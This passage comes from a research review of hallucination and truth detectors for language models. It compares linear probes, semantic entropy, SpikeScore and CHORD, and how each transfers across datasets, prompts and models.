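Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. Two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give the second activation opposite weights, but it varies so little that their scores mostly rise and fall together. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. The data in these experiments varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions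 in a space of 8,192.

Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A probe trained on the test domain ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores must rank them well too.

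The measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain. Anyone with the labels to train that probe could test the old one directly. The measure's main use here is to weaken an argument against a general signal, since two directions can be almost at right angles and still give similar scores.

### Erasing directions one at a time

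Ying and colleagues removed directions in stages to show that directions of different generality coexist. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted the part of every activation vector that lay along the probe's direction, and trained another probe on what remained. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and later directions also worked across domains. After removing five of these general directions, and then others shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domains but close to chance on others.

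A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. The team erased one type of truth from the activations and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the other domains and failed completely on the rest. This suggests that there are directions only some domains share.

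The experiments also show that a good in-distribution score is weak evidence that a probe will work on other data. So many directions are available that a probe can score almost perfectly on data like its training data by using a direction that is useless on all other data.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the versions of Llama 70B and 8B without post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar change only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

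Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. It also means that how well a detector transfers between two domains can change when the model is retrained. A company that retrains its model may therefore have to test its detector again, even if users keep asking the same questions.

### What joint training can establish

The researchers trained the joint probe on labelled examples from every domain on which they tested it, so its success on new statements from those domains is not out-of-distribution generalisation. It suggests that λ, the error of the best joint classifier in the domain adaptation bound, is small for these domains. It doesn't show that the same direction will work in a new domain.

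The joint direction might not represent anything the domains share. Suppose that true statements raise activation x and false ones lower it in one domain, and that activation y behaves the same way in another. Each activation stays at zero in the other domain. A probe that adds x and y separates true from false statements perfectly in both domains, but it only combines two unrelated signals. In a third domain, where the signal is in activation z and both x and y stay at zero, the probe gives every statement the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

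Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B by shifting its activations along various directions, and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Most domain-specific directions strengthened the preference slightly, but the general direction weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones rather than a direction the model itself uses. However, the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy, which could also explain the result, since steering along the sycophancy direction alone weakened the preference even more.

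A fairer test keeps whole domains out of training, as Liu and colleagues did. They tested their probe on eight datasets covering sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries, and chose all their settings without using any of these. The variety of training data mattered more than the amount, and an average of ten examples per training dataset was enough for good results. The probe scored 70% on the test datasets, a modest improvement over the roughly 63% from asking the model whether each answer was correct.

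That result is some evidence against (b). However, Liu and colleagues picked wrong options at random for multiple-choice questions, and for most other tasks they had GPT-4 invent "convincing but false" answers to set against the reference ones, so the models had not written the wrong answers themselves. A probe could score somewhat better by detecting GPT-4's style, which would carry over to new tasks without indicating falsehood. Ying and colleagues give a similar warning about their own data, and advise training on the widest possible range of examples while remembering that "coverage is never guaranteed".

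### Lies and mistakes

Most of this research is about falsehoods that the model has the information to recognise. Gemini was instructed to provide basic, widely known facts, so Llama almost certainly has information that contradicts a claim such as "Berlin is the capital of France". A direction learned from such falsehoods could completely miss errors that a model makes because it lacks the relevant information, such as an invented birthday.

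The labels also differ, because the expectation-inverted dataset counts a true sentence as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A perfect hallucination detector would not flag that sentence, so its AUROC on this dataset would be 0. The joint probe succeeds there by giving true sentences the scores that false ones get elsewhere, so it detects something closer to honesty than to truth. The other probes would do poorly even with the labels reversed, since an AUROC of 0.55 would only become 0.45. An instruction at the start of the conversation was enough to stop them from telling true sentences from false ones.

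Sycophantic lying is more relevant to hallucination. The results were much the same with only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, which ensured that every lie was also a wrong answer.

Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on lies that LLaMA3-8B had written itself. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about insects. The classifier had learned only from simple factual sentences, but it transferred impressively to this very different kind of text, judging 94% of the replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. But the prompt had told the model about the termites. The test also used only 104 of the 208 replies, after one of the researchers set aside those that were hard to classify, some because they contained hallucinations or exaggerations.

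The ten datasets of Orgad and colleagues come closer to the problem, since the errors are ones that models made while trying to answer. Probes that read the activations at the words giving the answer worked well in-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia for Mistral-7B. They transferred weakly to other datasets, even though the team counted an AUROC below 0.5 as the same distance above it (0.4 became 0.6), which raises the score of a probe that ranks answers backwards.

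They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes recognised questions on which a model gave many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Uncertainty was therefore the easier signal to find. A detector based on uncertainty could still be useful and general, but it would miss many of the confident errors discussed in the previous section.

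### From arithmetic to facts, but not to counting

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report the most surprising case of transfer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. The factual recall statements were about which country a city is in, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and". The counting statements took the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list.

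| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Factual recall | 0.96 |
| One-step arithmetic | Factual recall, with an instruction to judge each statement | 1.00 |
| Counting, two cities | Counting, five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting, five cities | Counting, five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

A wrong sum and a city in the wrong country have little in common on the surface, so the 0.96 is strong evidence of a shared signal. However, the model would probably have given both endings a low probability, so the probe may partly measure surprise. Surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the later layers, a probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities also works on negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the false ending "France" is probably more predictable than most true ones.

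The failures on harder statements have more than one cause. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82 on them, so the model carried a readable signal that the probe from the simpler task missed. On three-step arithmetic, even a probe trained on the task scored only 0.59 when the model was asked whether the sum was correct. The model may have carried very little signal there, at least at the last token, the only one the researchers examined. The harder statements were also longer, and the experiments did not separate the effects of length and difficulty.

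The layer also matters. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences without negation almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The direction that depends on negation dominated in these layers, was about as strong as the general direction at layer 12, and faded in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had examined only layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional pattern reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

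The wording of the prompt also changed the result. When "Is the following correct?" came before each statement, the directions for factual recall were almost at right angles to the original ones. Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, but direct tests of transfer also found that probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the prompt included it. However, probes trained on arithmetic worked better on factual recall when both tasks included the question. A probe may therefore need the same prompt it was trained with, even if the topic can change. This is a problem for a detector that has to score answers to whatever users type.

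### Answers that the model wrote itself

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, cited earlier for finding that hallucination directions are nearly at right angles between datasets, also studies the signal within each dataset. It uses pairs of correct and hallucinated answers that the dataset supplies and the model only reads. Across three models and three datasets, the direction from the average correct answer to the average hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.834 by itself. A well-tuned logistic regression using all the activations reached 0.952, and a small neural network did no better. Simple linear probes therefore seem to be enough for this kind of data, and more elaborate probes are unlikely to fix the failures on new data.

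Removing the difference between the two groups' averages reduced detection to chance, at 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because logistic regression can barely separate two groups with the same average.

The paper also argues that the directions differ between datasets because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. As support, it reports that when TruthfulQA was divided in two by subject, the directions for the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.12 between datasets. But the two halves also share the dataset's quirks, which could explain the similarity. Whatever the reason for the differences, probes did worse on new datasets. With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset to help them adapt, probes on Mistral-7B averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset.

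The paper's most important warning comes from a small test on Qwen2.5-7B. A probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. But the average-difference direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance, on 817 answers that the model had generated itself, 370 of which were hallucinations. The direction that separated the model's own correct answers from its hallucinations was almost at right angles to the first one (cosine −0.095). Both tests used the same model and benchmark, and the main difference was who had written the answers.

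Surprise could account for some of this, because a false answer supplied by a dataset may be one the model would hardly ever give, while a hallucination is one it did give. If so, a direction learned from supplied falsehoods will tend to miss the model's own errors, which a detector most needs to find, however many domains the training data cover. The test used one model and a single direction instead of a full probe, so it can't rule out a general signal in generated answers. To look for one, researchers would need to train a probe on models' own errors from many domains and test it on a domain left out of training. Orgad and colleagues had suitable errors but trained each probe on one dataset, while Liu and colleagues left out whole tasks but used errors the models had not made.

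## Detectors reported to work on unseen domains and unseen models

A probe that reads one direction in a model's activations works on new data only if that direction still separates true from false in that data. Some detectors avoid this requirement by measuring how unstable a model's answers are. If wrong answers are less stable than right ones in history, arithmetic and summarisation, these detectors should work in all three, even if their designers had data from only one.

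### Methods that train on nothing

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is the best known of these measures. The detector asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Some versions also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" form one group, so the entropy is 0 despite the different wording. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai form three groups with a share of 1/3 each, so the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10. If two of the dates had agreed, the entropy would have been 0.64.

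Sampling several answers to every question is slow. A semantic entropy probe avoids this by predicting the entropy from the activations for a single answer. Training it requires no true-or-false labels, because the target is computed from the model's own samples. But it is still trained, so it can fail on new data. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.670 over six datasets. The probe averaged 0.528 when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other five. The samples contained a signal that worked on all six datasets, but the probe had not learned a general way to predict it from the activations.

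Semantic entropy has no training set to overfit to, so in one sense it avoids the Samsung team's challenge. Its success doesn't show that a detector can learn from labelled hallucinations in one domain and then detect them in another, but a hospital has no reason to care whether its detector learned anything. By the definition given at the start, semantic entropy does generalise if 0.67 counts as useful. It also has fewer settings to tune than ReDeEP does. Its main settings are the number of samples, the randomness of the sampling and the rule for grouping answers.

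Scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.61 on competition mathematics to 0.71 on trivia and on questions about a passage. Other training-free methods did about as well on average. Comparing the wording of sampled answers scored 0.692, and InterrogateLLM, which tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, scored 0.702. Semantic entropy still misses errors that a model repeats every time, because their entropy is 0, the lowest possible value.

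### SpikeScore

Deng and colleagues looked for instability in a different place. Language models often abandon their first answer when a user keeps asking about it, and the team expected the reversals to be more abrupt when the first answer was wrong. Their detector, SpikeScore, works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question as usual.
2. The detector continues the conversation with stock prompts until it has 20 turns, counting the original answer as the first.
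3. A SAPLMA probe, trained on labelled answers from one dataset, gives the model's reply at each turn a score between 0 and 1.
4. The SpikeScore is the largest jump in this series of scores, as measured by its second difference.

The researchers wrote 40 prompts, ranging from "Great! Continue." to a demand for a rigorous critique. None mentions the topic or hints at the right answer. The early prompts are mild so they don't push the model into changing a correct answer.

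In one example, a woman makes 14 cookies for two guests, and the model has to work out how many each guest gets. It first answered 5, then corrected this to 7 when later prompted for a systematic analysis. At the next prompt it returned to 5, explaining that some cookies might be saved for later. A probe's score can rise and fall sharply during such reversals.

The second difference at turn k compares the score there with the scores on either side:

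second difference = s(k+1) − 2 × s(k) + s(k−1)

Suppose a conversation has five turns with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.25. The second differences at the three middle turns are:

- 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 + 0.3 = −1.3
- 0.25 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.75

The SpikeScore is the largest of these, ignoring signs, which is 1.3. In a conversation with steadier scores of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the second differences are 0, −0.1 and 0, so the SpikeScore is 0.1.

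Adding 0.3 to every score in a conversation, or adding a steady rise from turn to turn, would not change the SpikeScore. This probably helps it transfer to unfamiliar topics and formats, which may push all of a probe's scores up or down. If the push is about the same at every turn, it cancels out. But SpikeScore also ignores the level of the scores, so if a model repeats a false answer for 20 turns and the probe gives it 0.9 each time, the SpikeScore is 0.

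### Results on unseen datasets

Deng and colleagues used six datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), reading comprehension in many languages (Belebele), questions about a passage (CoQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and simple word problems (SVAMP). GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The team trained every detector on one dataset, tested it on each of the other five, and averaged the AUROCs.

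They compared SpikeScore with two other detectors designed to transfer. PRISM adds a prompt intended to make the truth of an answer stand out in the model's activations, then trains a probe on those activations. The prompt might affect transfer, since Poulis and colleagues found that putting a question before a statement can change which probes transfer. ICR Probe instead compares each layer's changes to the activations with where the model's attention is directed, and trains a classifier on how this relationship changes from layer to layer.

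The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show how much they depended on the training dataset.

| Detector | Average AUROC on unseen datasets | With the worst training dataset | With the best training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeScore | 0.786 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| ICR Probe | 0.744 | 0.706 | 0.807 |
| PRISM | 0.703 | 0.648 | 0.792 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.670 | no training | no training |
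| SAPLMA | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.553 |

SpikeScore averaged 0.787 on Qwen3-14B and 0.747 on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. It beat ICR Probe by only 0.001 on Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model.

CoQA was the best training dataset for SpikeScore, ICR Probe and PRISM on Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored slightly lower on the other five datasets than on all six, so CoQA's advantage did not come from an easier test. A user who trained SpikeScore on another dataset should therefore expect an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.80.

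SAPLMA and SpikeScore perform very differently even though both use the same kind of probe. A single score from the probe was only slightly better than chance on new data, but the jumps in its scores over a conversation were informative. The semantic entropy probe improved even more with this method, from 0.528 to 0.768. Deng and colleagues also replaced the probe with perplexity, which needs no labelled examples, and this version reached 0.716, compared with 0.643 for perplexity by itself. This means that much of the benefit comes from the follow-up conversation and not from anything a probe learned about truth.

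When a model reverses its position, its activations presumably change a good deal, and a probe's score may change with them even if the probe's direction has little to do with truth in that domain. SpikeScore needed very few training examples to come close to its best score when tested on the same dataset, while SAPLMA needed far more, which fits this explanation. Running SpikeScore with a probe that has random weights would be a good test. If that worked nearly as well, the method's success would be due to the conversation alone.

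The team checked several ways the spikes might disappear. They trained SpikeScore on CoQA, tested it on MATH and varied the random choice of prompts six times. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC stayed between 0.729 and 0.742. An instruction never to contradict the user or point out a mistake made little difference, apparently because the models stopped following it after four or five turns. Extra training in consistency over long conversations also made little difference, with an average AUROC of 0.741 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.746 for a version with that training.

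They were less strict about keeping the test data separate. To choose the length of the conversation, they plotted AUROC against the number of turns for all four models and all six datasets. Performance levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and later fell slightly, because long conversations produced errors even when the first answer had been right. They chose 20 turns. Each dataset that later served as an unseen test had therefore slightly influenced the detector's design. The curves are fairly flat around 20 turns, so this can't have raised the scores much. The length has more effect on the amount of computation, since checking one answer requires 19 further replies.

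RAGTruth was not among those six datasets. When trained on CoQA, SpikeScore had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 on RAGTruth across the four models, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for ICR Probe and 0.59 to 0.63 for SAPLMA. The test differed from the Samsung experiments, so these figures are not a direct reply to them. Deng and colleagues pooled RAGTruth's source passages, retrieved the four closest to each question, and had their own models write new answers. RAGTruth's human annotations describe the original answers, so they could not be used to label the new ones. Deng and colleagues also report one score per model rather than per task, and the Samsung team had shown that mixing tasks can raise such a score considerably.

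### What SpikeScore's theorem assumes

Deng and colleagues also give a theorem about how well SpikeScore separates hallucinations from correct answers. Let X be the SpikeScore of a random hallucination and Y that of a random correct answer. The probability that X is greater than Y is the AUROC, apart from ties. The theorem sets a minimum for this probability using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any quantity D with a positive mean m and a variance v:

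P(D > 0) ≥ m² / (m² + v)

For D, take the difference X − Y. The team measured three things on Llama-3.1-8B:

- The mean of X is more than twice the mean of Y.
- The standard deviation of X is at most 2.5 times that of Y.
- The standard deviation of Y is at most 0.2 times its mean.

Call the mean of Y μ and assume the worst that these measurements allow. The mean of X is then 2μ, so m = 2μ − μ = μ. The standard deviations are 0.2μ for Y and 0.5μ for X. The two answers are independent random draws, so their variances add up:

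v = (0.2μ)² + (0.5μ)² = 0.29μ²

The minimum is μ² / (μ² + 0.29μ²) = 1/1.29, or about 0.775.

The derivation is sound, but its three inputs were measured on the test datasets, and the theorem doesn't imply that they will hold on another dataset. Suppose that on a new dataset, the mean SpikeScore of hallucinations is only 1.2 times that of correct answers, while the standard deviations stay the same. Then m is 0.2μ, and the minimum is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.29), or about 0.12. This is below the 0.5 that tossing a coin would give, so the guarantee is not useful.

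Checking the three conditions on a new dataset also requires labels showing which answers are hallucinations, and anyone with those labels could calculate the AUROC directly. The theorem explains why SpikeScore worked where its designers measured it, but doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

Even on the measured data, the figure of 0.775 applies to the five test datasets pooled together. A pooled AUROC also compares hallucinations from one dataset with correct answers from another, so it isn't equivalent to an average over the separate datasets, although Deng and colleagues describe it as such. If each dataset supplies the same number of hallucinations and the same number of correct answers, only one comparison in five is within a single dataset. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the AUROC on an individual dataset can fall below the minimum. For three of the six training datasets,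 even the average over the test datasets was below 0.775.

### A benchmark with different results

All of these figures come from the team that invented SpikeScore. In June 2026, Li and colleagues released OpenHalDet, a benchmark that gives every detector the same model answers and labels. It gives some idea of how much such figures depend on the experimental set-up, but it is not an independent check, because its authors include all four of SpikeScore's. The paper cites SpikeScore but does not test it.

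OpenHalDet trains and tests each detector on the same dataset, which should be easier than testing on a different one. Yet across eight kinds of task and four language models, ICR Probe's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.74. Semantic entropy ranged from 0.51 to 0.76, and PRISM from 0.52 to 0.87. The best type of detector also changed with the task. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors based on token probabilities were best at multilingual reading comprehension, averaging 0.73 against 0.68 for those based on internal states. On science problems, the internal-state detectors did better, averaging 0.67 against 0.58.

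The next table compares the two papers' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The OpenHalDet column is an average over its question-answering datasets, which include three of the six that Deng and colleagues used.

| Detector | Trained on one dataset, tested on others (Deng and colleagues) | Trained and tested on the same dataset (OpenHalDet) |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.576 | 0.810 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.528 | 0.810 |
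| PRISM | 0.703 | 0.820 |
| ICR Probe | 0.744 | 0.607 |
| Semantic entropy (no training) | 0.670 | 0.625 |
| SpikeScore | 0.786 | not tested |

The probes in the first three rows do well on data like their training data and worse on other data, as is common, but ICR Probe does the reverse. The datasets don't seem to explain this, because OpenHalDet also includes Belebele and SVAMP, and ICR Probe's in-distribution scores were just as low on Belebele (0.59) and on simple mathematics (0.57). A detector should not do much better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so probably either one of the two papers overrates ICR Probe or the other underrates it.

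Semantic entropy has a similar problem, although it involves no training. On Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHalDet gives it an average of 0.51, barely above chance, on two sets of simple mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Deng and colleagues reported 0.69 on SVAMP with the same model, and a later paper by the same group reported 0.73 on GSM8K. The semantic entropy probe scored 0.83 on the same mathematics problems in OpenHalDet, which is also odd. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, one would expect it to do about as well as semantic entropy itself, or somewhat better if it smooths out the noise from using only five samples.

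The papers don't explain these differences. They used different models to label the answers (GPT-4o for SpikeScore and GPT-4o-mini for OpenHalDet), and OpenHalDet left out noncommittal answers. The code for each detector may also have differed. ICR Probe's average differed by about 0.14 between the two set-ups, more than three times SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe. The ranking of these detectors and the exact size of SpikeScore's margin over chance are therefore uncertain.

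Only a much larger error would eliminate that margin. SpikeScore averaged at least 0.69 on unseen datasets for each of the four models and six training datasets. The shifts were ordinary ones, such as from trivia to arithmetic and from English to other languages. If another team finds anything similar, then claim (b), that detectors must fail under ordinary shifts, and claim (c), that none has generalised yet, are both false. However, most of the answers were short and had a clear reference answer, so the results are little evidence of how detectors would perform on long summaries or reports.

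### Transfer to a new language model

SpikeScore needs a probe trained on the language model it will check. In October 2026, the four researchers behind SpikeScore and a fifth addressed transfer between models in *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026). They first checked how well ordinary methods transfer, training a small neural network on one model's activations and testing it on another's. Over five pairs of models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance. Standard probes also fell to about chance between three models whose activation vectors had the same length, so differences in length are not the main obstacle.

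For each of 5,000 questions, Deng and colleagues found the ten others with the most similar activations in one model, then did the same in a second model. The two lists shared between 3% and 11% of their entries, compared with about 0.2% for lists chosen at random. So questions that lie near each other in one model are more likely than chance to lie near each other in the other, even though the coordinates differ.

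The team therefore tried features based on the distances between a model's activations at different tokens, at different layers and in different parts of the vector. They used these distances to combine the activations into a summary. A detector trained on summaries from one model reached 0.69 to 0.73 on another model.

Distances are appealing partly because they would stay the same if a second model stored the same information along different axes. But the summaries also contain the activations themselves, which would change, so this stability can't fully explain the transfer.

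CHORD, the full detector, learns which relations matter:

1. It stretches each activation vector to a common length by spacing out the numbers and filling the gaps with zeros.
2. It selects some layers and some tokens of the answer, and cuts each vector into blocks. Every combination of layer, token and block becomes a node in a network.
3. It links every pair of nodes, and records how far apart they are in the model and how similar their contents are.
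4. An attention mechanism passes information along the links and combines the nodes into one vector, from which a classifier estimates whether the answer is true.

During training, CHORD repeatedly sets aside one of the models it is learning from and treats it as new. It then favours changes to the detector that improve its performance on that model. This kind of training, called meta-learning, makes the detector less likely to rely on quirks of a single model.

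Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They trained detectors on two families and tested them on the third, with seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, code and software tools. The test questions were new, but they came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. CHORD's average AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM, the best training-free method, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for ordinary probes. CHORD scored highest in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, although its lead on code was small (0.734 against 0.694).

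Both of CHORD's main components seem necessary. Its average fell to 0.708 without the attention mechanism and to 0.727 when ordinary training replaced meta-learning. Both reduced versions score about the same as InterrogateLLM, which needs no labelled answers.

The labels may make the task somewhat easier, because Deng and colleagues count "I don't know" replies as truthful. These replies probably look much the same in every domain and model, so a detector could score higher by recognising them without learning anything about false claims. The size of this effect depends on how often the models declined to answer.

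### A new benchmark with the model fixed

Deng and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which is closer to the Samsung experiments. They kept the language model fixed, trained each detector on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The table shows the averages for both tests.

| Detector | New model family, same benchmark | Same model, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |
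| InterrogateLLM (no training) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary probes | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |

Ordinary probes failed completely on new models but kept a modest margin on new benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the probes can learn useful signals of hallucination but fail on new models because activations differ between models. They add that the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training data also differed.

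The probes also scored better on new benchmarks than those in the SpikeScore study and the Samsung experiments, perhaps because they were trained on six benchmarks with very different tasks rather than one dataset at a time. Variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, since Liu and colleagues had also found that varied training data improve transfer. Even so, these ordinary probes did worse on unfamiliar tasks than InterrogateLLM, which needs no training.

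CHORD beat the training-free methods on new benchmarks, which is further evidence against claim (b), from a different method than SpikeScore. Which of the two works better is unknown. CHORD's average of 0.78 is almost the same as SpikeScore's 0.786 on Llama-3.1-8B, but the datasets were different, and CHORD was trained on six of them at a time instead of one. Deng and colleagues did not compare CHORD with SpikeScore, PRISM or ICR Probe.

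The CHORD paper warns that its two tests are not evidence that CHORD can handle an unseen model and an unseen benchmark at the same time, because neither test changed both. A company that adopts a new language model for a new kind of task would face both changes at once.

The SpikeScore, CHORD and OpenHalDet papers test no model larger than Llama-3.3-70B, and the SpikeScore experiments stopped at 14 billion parameters. Within this range, detection did not seem to get worse as models got larger. SpikeScore did better on the larger model in each family, and CHORD's highest average for any model, 0.830, was on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But both detectors read activations, which most commercial services withhold, although the version of SpikeScore that uses perplexity needs only token probabilities.

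## Whether a narrower target makes the problem solvable

SpikeScore and CHORD each give a single score meant to cover every kind of error. Some researchers think this is the wrong goal because "hallucination" is one name for several failures with different causes. They think a detector for just one of these failures might keep working on new data where a general detector fails.

Dubanowska and colleagues lean towards this view. They compare their field with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Many published defences failed as soon as other researchers attacked them. Nicholas Carlini, who broke a number of them, advised restricting the scope of a defence instead of trying to cover all cases. For example, a defence might claim to work only against changes below a certain size, and other people can then test that claim. The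 comparison is imperfect, because an attacker looks for the worst case, while nobody designs hallucinations to escape detection.

The Samsung team recommend work on "specific, clearly defined sub-hallucinations", in addition to the exact definition and the marking of faulty words in their guidelines. They suggest studying whether a model knows the person or thing it is asked about, and how it switches between a supplied document and its stored knowledge.

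### Different errors, different signals

Tong and colleagues divide errors into four kinds: the model lacks the fact, has learned something false, follows a misleading phrase in the question, or wavers between answers. They expect a different signal to work best for each kind. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of factual questions (ScientistQA and TriviaQA), simple mathematics (GSM8K) and questions about a passage (DROP).

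| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing influential phrases | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Best internal-state detector | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares samples) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy (compares samples) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck (compares with evidence) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

No detector is best everywhere, and the four kinds of error don't fully explain why. Tong and colleagues attribute SelfCheckGPT's good score on GSM8K to the many errors there in which the model lacked knowledge or wavered. But semantic entropy, which also measures disagreement between samples, scored no better than chance on the same problems.

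The phrase-removal detector is a narrow method that transfers. It was trained on questions about scientists and tested, without changes, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.61 for SAPLMA. However, the new questions kept the same format, in which the detector receives two candidate answers.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found similar variation among statistics computed from a model's internal states. On the most severe errors, a statistic based on activations reached 0.92 in mathematics, while one based on attention did best in history (0.75) and counting (0.65).

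Benchmarks often hide these differences. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and score hallucinations, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition, a swapped name and an invalid inference. They conclude that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from different benchmarks are often not comparable.

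A general detector may still be the right goal, because different causes can produce the same symptom. A model may change its answer under questioning because it never learned the fact or because its reasoning went wrong, and SpikeScore could detect either problem.

### Marking the faulty words

Asking a detector to mark the exact error makes its task more specific, but people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps every annotator's marks, with about 11 annotators per answer. They compared each annotator's marks with the characters that most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when they required identical boundaries. A detector as good as a typical annotator would therefore seem mediocre on the first measure and poor on the second.

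Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving measure that accepts any mark lying wholly inside an annotated error, but it creates the opposite problem. They show that a detector could get a perfect score by marking one character in each error, which would cover only 3% of the faulty text.

Names, dates and citations have clearer boundaries than most claims. This makes them a natural target for a narrow detector.

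### Whether the model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. With a sparse autoencoder, they found some features that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The best of these worked for all four types. One known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature was active on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

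These features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost every question. The model had also declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but after the "known" feature was strengthened, it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

A later study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), supports the transfer between types. It used four Polish models and questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, some famous and some invented. Probes trained on one type and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The large drops all involved cities, for which the question began "What is" instead of "Who is". Transfer to cities was almost perfect when every question had the same wording, so even this narrow signal depended on the form of the prompt.

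A model can recognise a name, however, without knowing the facts about the person. All four models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But under a strict judge, the smallest model answered correctly every time for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. Brzezinka found no measure that reliably separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes across the four models. Semantic entropy scored up to 0.87, better than his measures of how widely activity spreads through the network.

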